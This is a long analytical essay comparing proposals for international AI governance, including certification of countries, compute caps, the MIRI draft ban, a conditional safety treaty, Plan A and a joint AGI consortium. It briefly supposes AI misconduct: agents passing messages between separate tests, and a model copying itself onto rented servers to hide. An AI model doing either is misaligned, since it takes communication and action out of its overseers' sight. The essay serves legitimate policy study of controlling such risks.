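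The UN panel cannot tell governments which row of the table applies to them. Tucker and colleagues quote its finding that "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood of outcomes such as extinction is available. That probably reflects the science honestly, but it leaves a government free to assume whichever figure suits its existing policy. Surveys of experts would not settle the matter either, because their forecasts of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries.

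Supporters have two good replies. First, Pouget and colleagues concede that shared understanding does not guarantee cooperation, but they think it was a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. A panel can therefore be worth having even if it achieves nothing alone. Second, a panel costs far less than an inspectorate, so even a small benefit may justify it. If a panel raised the pessimist's estimate of the leading states' chance of joining from 40 to 45 per cent, the expected reduction in risk would grow by about 0.03 percentage points, by the formula for the whole strategy.

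The other reply is that pooling evidence has practical uses, whatever anyone's estimate of extinction risk. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. A company that finds its agents passing messages between separate tests may think this is a quirk until it learns that three competitors have seen the same thing. A panel could also support an existing agreement. Ho and colleagues mention the scientists who assess ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol, and an AI treaty would likewise need someone to advise when its thresholds had become too loose.

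### Certifying countries

A certifying organisation tries to change incentives directly. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole countries and leave each to regulate its own companies. They call this jurisdictional certification.

The IAIO would first develop a standard with national regulators. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a country would have to license models trained with more than a trillion trillion operations, companies that train models on a large scale, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would have to turn away unlicensed developers, account for the chips they bought, and report customers who were training frontier models. The thresholds would need regular revision because better algorithms achieve more with the same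 number of operations.

Auditors would then check that the country had put the standard into law and that its regulator could enforce it. Large countries would inspect their own companies, while small ones could ask the IAIO to do the technical work. Trager and colleagues prefer this to international inspection of companies, mainly because inspectors who learn how a frontier model works could pass the knowledge on. Some states are thought to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. Auditing the regulator avoids most of this problem, though whoever writes the standards also needs to know what the newest algorithms can do. A government could recommend a stricter threshold without revealing why, but other governments might then see no reason to adopt it.

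A country that passed would receive a certificate, and members would admit AI products only if every country in the products' supply chain had one. Members could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. Each member would apply these rules through its own law, so the IAIO would not punish anyone.

Sanctions are weakened because every government would rather leave the burden of punishing a violator to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues add an optional rule that a country could keep its certificate only if its own law contained the trade restrictions. Punishment would then be automatic, and governments would have to coordinate to prevent it. However, if a country with a large market left, others might follow until the arrangement collapsed.

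The design is based on three existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results. It has no enforcement powers, but the US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment against ICAO standards and can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short. China and the EU have related policies. The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way and also has no enforcement powers, but ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that doesn't comply. The Financial Action Task Force puts countries with weak controls against money laundering on a "grey" or "black" list. Its assessors examine a country's laws and whether it achieves eleven practical outcomes.

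That last feature guards against companies holding a certificate without following the practices it covers, one of two common failures that *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies. The other is a scheme that people follow faithfully but that misses its goal. AI is particularly prone to this second failure, because even if a regulator made every company run the required tests, the tests could still miss a dangerous ability.

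### A country that loses its certificate

A hypothetical medium-sized country is due for an audit. Its law follows the standard, but its regulator has nine employees, none of whom has ever visited a data centre. The auditors discover that one operator has rented 20,000 chips to an unlicensed company. The IAIO publishes the finding and offers help, as ICAO did after it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. The government declines the help because the unlicensed company is popular and employs many people, and the country loses its certificate.

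Members stop buying the country's AI services. A carmaker in a certified country has to replace a navigation system trained in the uncertified one or lose the right to sell its cars in other member states. Chip deliveries also stop, so the data centre cannot expand, though nobody shuts it down. Within months, exporters that have never broken a rule are complaining to the government.

Suppose the country makes a profit of $3 billion a year on exports that contain AI, two-thirds of it from member states, and its companies gain $500 million a year from lax regulation. Losing the certificate would cost the country $2 billion a year, so the government has good reason to hire more inspectors. If only a tenth of the $3 billion came from member states, the loss would be $300 million, and the country would do better to keep its lax rules. In either case, the unlicensed company may have finished training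 its model before the auditors arrived.

### What exists now

Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the structure of the IAIO within six months of a summit. Three years later, no such body exists, although some governments have begun work on shared testing methods.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes that study and test AI. It grew out of the network of national AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Comparable tests are valuable because two institutes that ask the same model different questions can reach different conclusions about it. The network does not audit countries or issue certificates.

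The Paris declaration gives it a modest role. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026, with most of the roughly fifty participants joining by video. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. The updated list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Sakana AI was on the first list but is not on the second. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc's *AI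 firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The signatories promise to establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recognise that existing networks, including the network of institutes, can help make results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. Developers will disclose the known risks of their models and build in ways to shut them down, including during training and internal use.

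Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that thinks its current arrangements are adequate need change very little. They promise strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise requires little where authorities have set few. Governments also seem to have hesitated over the wording. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

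The declaration covers part of the IAIO's first stage. It promises common standards, but no audits of national regulators, certificates or trade restrictions. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring into the discussion the United States and China, the two markets whose absence would most weaken a certificate.

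### Markets that developers need

Certification can restrain a developer only if the developer needs something that certified countries control. The nine governments that signed in Paris include some rich economies, but a Chinese or American company could lose access to all nine markets and still have an enormous one at home. Members would also suffer if the best AI came from an uncertified country, because they would have to forbid their own hospitals and manufacturers to use it. Each would be tempted to make exceptions.

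The aviation precedent is weaker here than it first appears. An airline flying from Nairobi to New York must enter American airspace, but a company can use a model's output without leaving a trace in the finished product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also acknowledge that the permanent members of the Security Council have broadly shared interests in aviation and in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but somewhat divergent interests in AI.

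Existential risk poses a further difficulty because the most dangerous system might never be sold. A company could use a model internally to design the next one, and a trade ban would affect neither. The IAIO would also exclude AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to arise first in civilian AI and hoped that civilian rules would be a useful testing ground for military ones.

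Defenders of certification can answer some of this. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major players, whose trade rules would give others a reason to join. Large markets have had this effect before. When the EU adopted its data protection law in 2016, Apple, Google and Microsoft changed their privacy policies to keep their European customers, and the law influenced companies or governments in at least 120 countries. Trager and colleagues also cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement tied to trade or finance are the most likely to succeed.

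Restricting access to chips is a stronger answer, because even a company that never sells its model abroad needs chips to train it. If the countries that dominate the chip supply belonged to the IAIO, an uncertified developer could lose access to hardware as well as customers. This approach has the same limits as PauseAI's supply-chain route.

Certification therefore looks most useful for stopping developers from escaping strict rules by moving to a laxer country, but it cannot create those rules. Trager and colleagues presume that regulators in the leading AI countries have already begun to regulate, and that the IAIO would spread this regulation to other countries. If the US and China let their companies build superintelligence, certifying every other country would hardly affect the risk.

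## Organisations that enforce limits on AI development

Any serious limit on superintelligence must restrict companies in the United States and China. Three proposals explain how an agreement could do this. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would immediately halt progress towards superintelligence. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would stop a model only after official testers judged it too dangerous. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let development continue, but slowly and in public.

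### The MIRI draft agreement

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out what such a ban might look like in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

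| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| More than 10²², but below the ban | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

Trager and colleagues would merely require a licence for training above 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. The agreement would not recall them. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, so governments could not stop people from using them. They could still stop large-scale further training, which is why older models have a lower limit.

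Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, while a data centre with 100,000 could perform 10²⁴ in under three hours. Each government would have 120 days to gather its clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely.

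These limits would weaken quickly if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to less than one within three years, and governments would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. To avoid this, the agreement restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted project as controlled (monitored) or banned. Nobody could legally fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific uses such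 as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling could continue if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. Its only initial members would be the United States and China. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, keep a list of approved training methods and propose changes to the limits. The Body's Director-General could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and the developer would have to show officials all its code and data. A German company wanting to train a medium-sized chatbot would therefore need permission from both the United States and China, although Germany would have no seat on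 the Council. The Director-General could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the highest limit, unless a Council member objected.

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign this agreement, so they sketch a hypothetical six-stage route to it. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They then send each other confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance, and the agreement takes effect in the fourth. The fifth is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, above all alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and no one builds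 superintelligence until the sixth.

This gradual approach conflicts with the same paper's warning against waiting. Once someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously pose this problem. Models have advanced a long way since then, and the gradual approach has no set dates.

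### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would not necessarily stop any AI development when it takes effect, because crossing its compute threshold would only bring a developer under supervision. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would have little consensus to guide them, since the thresholds in earlier proposals for international agreements differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

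Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test a model repeatedly during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and risk management procedures. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core will be damaged. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the government would have to ensure that the model's development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and makes no exception for an international laboratory.

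Under the treaty, if testers discover halfway through training that a company's model can copy itself onto rented servers and hide there, the institute reports this and the government orders the company to stop, while every other developer carries on. This halts far less development than the MIRI agreement, which would have stopped all of them months earlier, but it works only if the testers notice what the model can do.

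Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are immature. Rewording a question can change a model's score, and Britain's institute has said that testing cannot currently certify that a system is safe. Poor results are easier to interpret than good ones, because a model that fails a demanding biology test probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that passes may still be unable to help an amateur make one.

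The treaty's wording makes this uncertainty more important. Institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the treaty requires a pause only if they determine that it does. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer would have to stop under the first rule but could continue under the second. The choice between these rules could matter more than the compute threshold, because it determines whether developers must show that the risk is acceptable or institutes must show that it is not.

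Nationality is another difficulty, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results, and each would be judging companies that its own government hopes will win. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

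### Plan A

The AI Futures Project designed Plan A to slow development without stopping it for long. After the deal of 2029, countries declare their data centres and pause new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under what the group calls total research transparency. Companies may look for new algorithms but have to publish what they find, so rival firms, foreign governments and independent scientists can spot a dangerous idea early. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Companies do not release their trained models, since anyone who downloaded one could remove its safeguards or use it in a secret project.

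In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, governments act together through a body called the Consortium, which decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. It also makes sure that publicly available AI is bad at AI research, and at one point it pauses AI progress altogether. Without the deal between governments, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, so the deal delays it by about ten years.

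Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to stop either side from breaking out of the deal. It lets each country destroy the other's data centres, but it would lose its own as a result. China would put its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could quickly reach them, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country would rather destroy its own chips than let the other take them. The arrangement covers only chips that governments know about, which the group puts at 98.5 per cent of the existing stock, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

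The group prefers this to an indefinite halt mainly because it expects any treaty to collapse eventually. If a halt ended after ten years, the race might resume with little learned about how to control more capable systems, and secret projects would have had a decade to catch up.

### The beliefs behind each design

| | MIRI agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a limit | A training run above a fixed size, or research on a banned subject | A safety institute's finding that a model is too dangerous | The US-China deal, then a joint decision to ban a particular method |
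| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Safety institutes judge and governments enforce | Governments bargain, and the most powerful have the most say |
| What stays allowed | Existing models, small training runs and specialised AI | Models below the threshold, and larger ones that satisfy the testers | Public research, gradual progress and widespread use of AI |
| Belief that justifies the cost | Nobody will soon know how to make superintelligence safe, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable | Testers can recognise a dangerous model in time to stop it | A race would probably end in disaster, but slow and public progress could end well |

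The case for the conditional treaty depends on how reliably testers can identify dangerous models in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that developers want to train ten large models, one of which would cause a catastrophe, and that testers catch 80 per cent of catastrophic models but wrongly stop 10 per cent of safe ones. The treaty would then allow about eight of the nine safe models and leave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The MIRI agreement would prevent the catastrophe but block all nine safe models. Someone who doubts that any of the ten is dangerous will think even the conditional treaty excessive.

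Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project agree that the present race will probably end badly, but they disagree about whether AI itself can help prevent that. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on increasingly capable systems to speed up alignment research while people still control them. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest problems, and that any system strong enough to solve them may already be too dangerous to trust. They think such a plan might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. The extra progress that Plan A allows would mostly add danger if they are right, but if they are wrong, the MIRI agreement would deprive safety researchers of their best tools.

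### How the limits could end

Nearly every proposal to limit AI expects the limits to end, but few explain how to tell when they should. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these agreements sets conditions for ending it once it has succeeded, and they mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

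Finke therefore graded the conditions that an AI agreement could use. These are some of the results.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium |
| A member withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
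| States create a joint AI development project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium |

A fixed end date for the limits is easy to check but is unrelated to how dangerous AI is. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could also spend the last year preparing to race. An absence of incidents would be weak evidence that the limits could safely end, because safe use of today's models would not show that more powerful ones were safe. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. If the limits ended only once a particular country had joined a joint project, that country could keep everyone else bound by refusing to join.

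Progress in safety research scores best, but it is hard to measure. In an example that Finke describes, a group of testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. After the system opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too soon.

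The MIRI agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that its methods work, strong controls on misuse exist, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. These are sensible aims, but someone would have to decide whether each had been met. Finke's limits would instead last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

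These approaches differ in what happens when governments disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that after five years the United States and China each have an independent 70 per cent chance of wanting the limits to continue. If both must agree to an extension, as Finke suggests, the probability that the limits continue is 49 per cent. If both must agree to lift them, as in the MIRI agreement, it is 91 per cent, provided neither country withdraws. The second rule protects better against a hasty return to racing, but it gives a government that might later change its mind more reason not to sign, which is why Finke ranks sovereignty above ease of verification.

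The rules for withdrawal also differ. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members might need to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Without such a country, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. The MIRI agreement requires twelve months' notice, and a departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse, and the other members would then have to decide whether to use force.

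### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. The world would go without useful AI, governments could abuse their new powers, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the plan would hurt industry and financial markets. They reply that existing models would remain available and that specialised AI could still improve. Even so, a general-purpose system that might have found a cure for a disease would arrive years later, and some people would die in the meantime.

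Whether a halt is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the risk. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a halt delayed it by ten years (both figures are illustrative). The delay would lead to 100 million deaths, or 1.25 per cent of a world population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. The pessimist in the earlier calculation believed that a working organisation would halve a 10 per cent risk, a reduction of 5 points, and so should still favour a halt. Somebody who put the risk at 1 per cent would expect a reduction of only half a point and should oppose it. The slim chance that governments will agree hardly affects this comparison, because the deaths from delay would occur only if a halt happened.

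The break-even level of risk would change under other assumptions. Anyone who cares about future generations should accept a halt at a much lower level of risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The break-even level would be higher if the calculation included the extra income that AI might bring, or if the halt were longer. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose could last for decades. They concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can continue if alignment turns out to be harder than people hoped.

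The other two designs were meant to require smaller sacrifices than the MIRI agreement, but they accept some risk that it would avoid. Under the conditional treaty, the only losses are the models that testers stop and the time and money that companies spend on audits. Under Plan A, people keep building data centres, and most of the economy comes to run on AI.

### If the agreement collapses

Plan A holds back software but lets chips accumulate, which creates a danger if the deal breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson, compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the flames. If the number of chips doubled every year for ten years (an illustrative rate), there would be about a thousand times as many when the deal broke down. AI systems improving their own software could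 then advance far faster than they would have in 2029.

Algorithms are a problem as well as chips. Davidson points out that a country that broke the deal could immediately use every algorithm the Consortium had banned, because companies would already have published them. Many more companies and countries would also have enough computing power to join in.

This objection is strongest for people who think the present danger is moderate. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, considers a world in which a shortage of chips would have prevented runaway self-improvement and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent. In that world, the stored-up chips could cause the runaway self-improvement that the plan was meant to prevent. Suppose the risk would fall to 3 per cent if the deal held and rise to 30 per cent if it collapsed. The deal would then be worth making only if the chance of collapse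 were below 26 per cent. For someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent without a deal and 60 per cent after a collapse, the deal would be worth making even if the chance of collapse were 82 per cent.

The AI Futures Project's main safeguard in case an agreement collapses is mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to destroy computing hardware before anyone can use it to develop dangerous AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether governments would accept this. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, but the clearest sign that AI had become dangerous might be a consensus among experts who are known for disagreeing. A country whose economy relied less on AI could also start the destruction simply to weaken its rival. The safeguard could therefore make governments less willing to sign the agreement, even though it would make a collapse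 less dangerous.

The MIRI agreement would let less risk build up, because it bans the research that would produce a stock of forbidden algorithms, and the Executive Council could cap the number of new chips. But it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues considered destroying them and the factories that make them, which might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided that the chips were too useful to lose and that monitoring could keep them safe.

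### Who watches the people in charge of monitoring

An organisation that can find secret AI projects can also help a government watch its citizens. Plan A would let governments read, as plain text, nearly everything that passes through AI systems. If people come to use AI to run businesses, fight elections and get personal advice, governments would be able to read most of what matters in public and private life.

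The plan reserves very little computing for private use. According to the critical essay, companies could use the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide to run consumer services without keeping any records. Up to 100 million more could offer partial privacy, and up to 100 billion would have no privacy protection. If all three limits were reached, about one chip in a million would be fully private. The essay adds that governments have elaborate ways to punish each other for leaving the deal, but citizens have no comparable way to punish a government that drops the privacy rules.

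One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the plan would still work with a much larger private share and without the ban on publishing advanced models. The author also argued that a race would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but a weaker answer to the essay's complaint, because a government could adopt the monitoring without the privacy. The author accepted that this might happen.

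Inspectors under the MIRI agreement would have less reason to read what users type, because they mainly need to know whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. But AI researchers would have less freedom. Foreign officials could interview them, governments could track where they worked, and some subjects would become illegal to teach. American nuclear law sets a precedent by treating some information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, although the courts have never settled whether that violates the right to free speech.

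Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. They also suggest keeping the new powers narrow and public, and having several countries share them. Their comparison of the two risks is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away or impossible, people would have given up real freedoms to prevent a dictatorship that would not have happened.

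### Settling disputes

The scenario shows how governments might settle a dispute under Plan A without a formal procedure. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system learn new skills while it works. The method could be extremely profitable, but it would undermine safety testing because a model could acquire a dangerous ability after passing its tests. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The US president calls Xi Jinping, the two men threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

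The critical essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements normally replace this kind of bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is meant to do. Without rules, the outcome depends on which side has more power, so there is also little reason to expect wise decisions. The author who replied said the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The group thinks even loose bargaining would be better than the present race. Another critic, Séb Krier, made nearly the opposite complaint, that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. The group replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the reverse is true.

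The Chinese discovery would have played out differently under the other two designs. Under the MIRI agreement, the research would probably have been illegal from the start, and the company could not have used the method in a medium-sized training run without an American inspector's signature. Under the conditional treaty, a Chinese institute would probably have tested the model. If the institute found the risk acceptable, the Americans would have had no clear way to overrule it.

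Both procedures are more predictable than a telephone call between presidents, but each has a flaw. A veto would let the United States or China block the other's products for commercial reasons and call it a safety decision. Leaving the decision to the developer's own country would fail in the cases that worry its rivals. A neutral tie-breaker might solve both problems, but the author suspects that Beijing would reject any arrangement Washington would accept, and vice versa.

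## Organisations that build advanced AI jointly

Governments could build the most advanced AI together, in a single project that pools their chips, money and researchers. A country that owned part of the leading project would have less reason to race against it. If governments only set limits on AI, companies still develop it, and each government has to monitor what the others allow.

Cost is another argument for pooling resources. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that training frontier models has become too expensive for universities, start-ups and almost every company except a few technology giants, their AI partners and their Chinese equivalents. It suggests an American-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would pay for shared data centres.

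### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for two very different organisations. One is a shared laboratory for safety research, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe. They reason that safety research is underfunded because it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. The laboratory would publish its safety findings, while member states could own or cheaply license any commercially valuable discoveries. Companies would build AI as before.

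The other version is an exclusive project, the only one allowed to build the most advanced systems. The physics laboratory is a poor guide to this version because companies don't want to build giant particle colliders. But several companies already have the chips and staff to build frontier AI, so governments would have to ban them from doing so to make the project exclusive.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

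Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe the exclusive version most clearly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work as well as people can.

The United States and China might lead the founding group, but the founders would have to promise early on that every other country could join, because the ban needs as many countries as possible. All members would enforce the ban and share the benefits. Only a small, carefully vetted staff would work on the advanced systems, because this would keep secrets safer.

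Outside MAGIC, members would prohibit training runs above a threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations, the figure the MIRI agreement later used. Cloud companies, which already record the size of the jobs they run, would have to refuse anything larger. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

Researchers at the organisation would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and try to build equivalents that they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to be slower to develop and less attractive commercially, so in an open market, companies that cut corners would beat those that didn't. A monopoly would remove that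 competitive pressure. They also argue that a system's abilities could grow rapidly during training, so testing it afterwards might be too late. They want all such training to happen in one closely watched facility, where a run could be stopped at the first sign of danger.

The research could itself be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get a large model's abilities from a much smaller one that is easier to understand, anyone who stole the technique could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more powerful. Staff would therefore work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaking secrets. The site would be somewhere neutral, perhaps Singapore.

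Hausenloy and colleagues find the Manhattan Project encouraging because the US military kept it secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed its bomb designs to Moscow during those years. A spy at MAGIC might be able to steal the trained model itself as well as its design, since the model is a file.

Members would first benefit from scientific discoveries made with specialised AI, such as new medical treatments. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. Later, if MAGIC could control more general systems, members would use them across their economies and divide the gains fairly.

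Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose their own bans, which a treaty would then join together. *Taking control* (2023) also pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute, so that MAGIC's researchers could work without competitors. The cap would account for much of the reduction in risk, and governments could adopt it without building MAGIC. MAGIC would add a way to continue developing AI under the cap, and something to offer countries in return for accepting it.

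### Votes in Intelsat

MAGIC's designers say little about how its members would make decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system, for an answer. The United States could have built such a system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, so Congress committed it to an international system in 1962. In 1964 the United States founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and by 1969 the satellites covered the world.

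Members' shares of the vote depended on their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and a cap on newcomers' votes meant that its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent.

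| Members voting in favour | Share of votes | Important decision (needs 72.6%) | Budget or launch after 60 days (needs 68.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 60.1% | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 68.6% | Fails | Passes |
| United States and Europeans with 12.5% | 72.6% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.9% | Fails | Fails |

The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it permanently, and nobody could do anything important against American wishes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

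Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules into a tentative plan. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares. Eight other founding members (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that refrained from training frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The project would pay one or more existing companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit.

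With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If all shares counted towards the total, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent of the votes, almost everything the other founders held. But companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares without getting votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and would meet the first condition alone. The allies would then depend on the second condition for protection, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits it.

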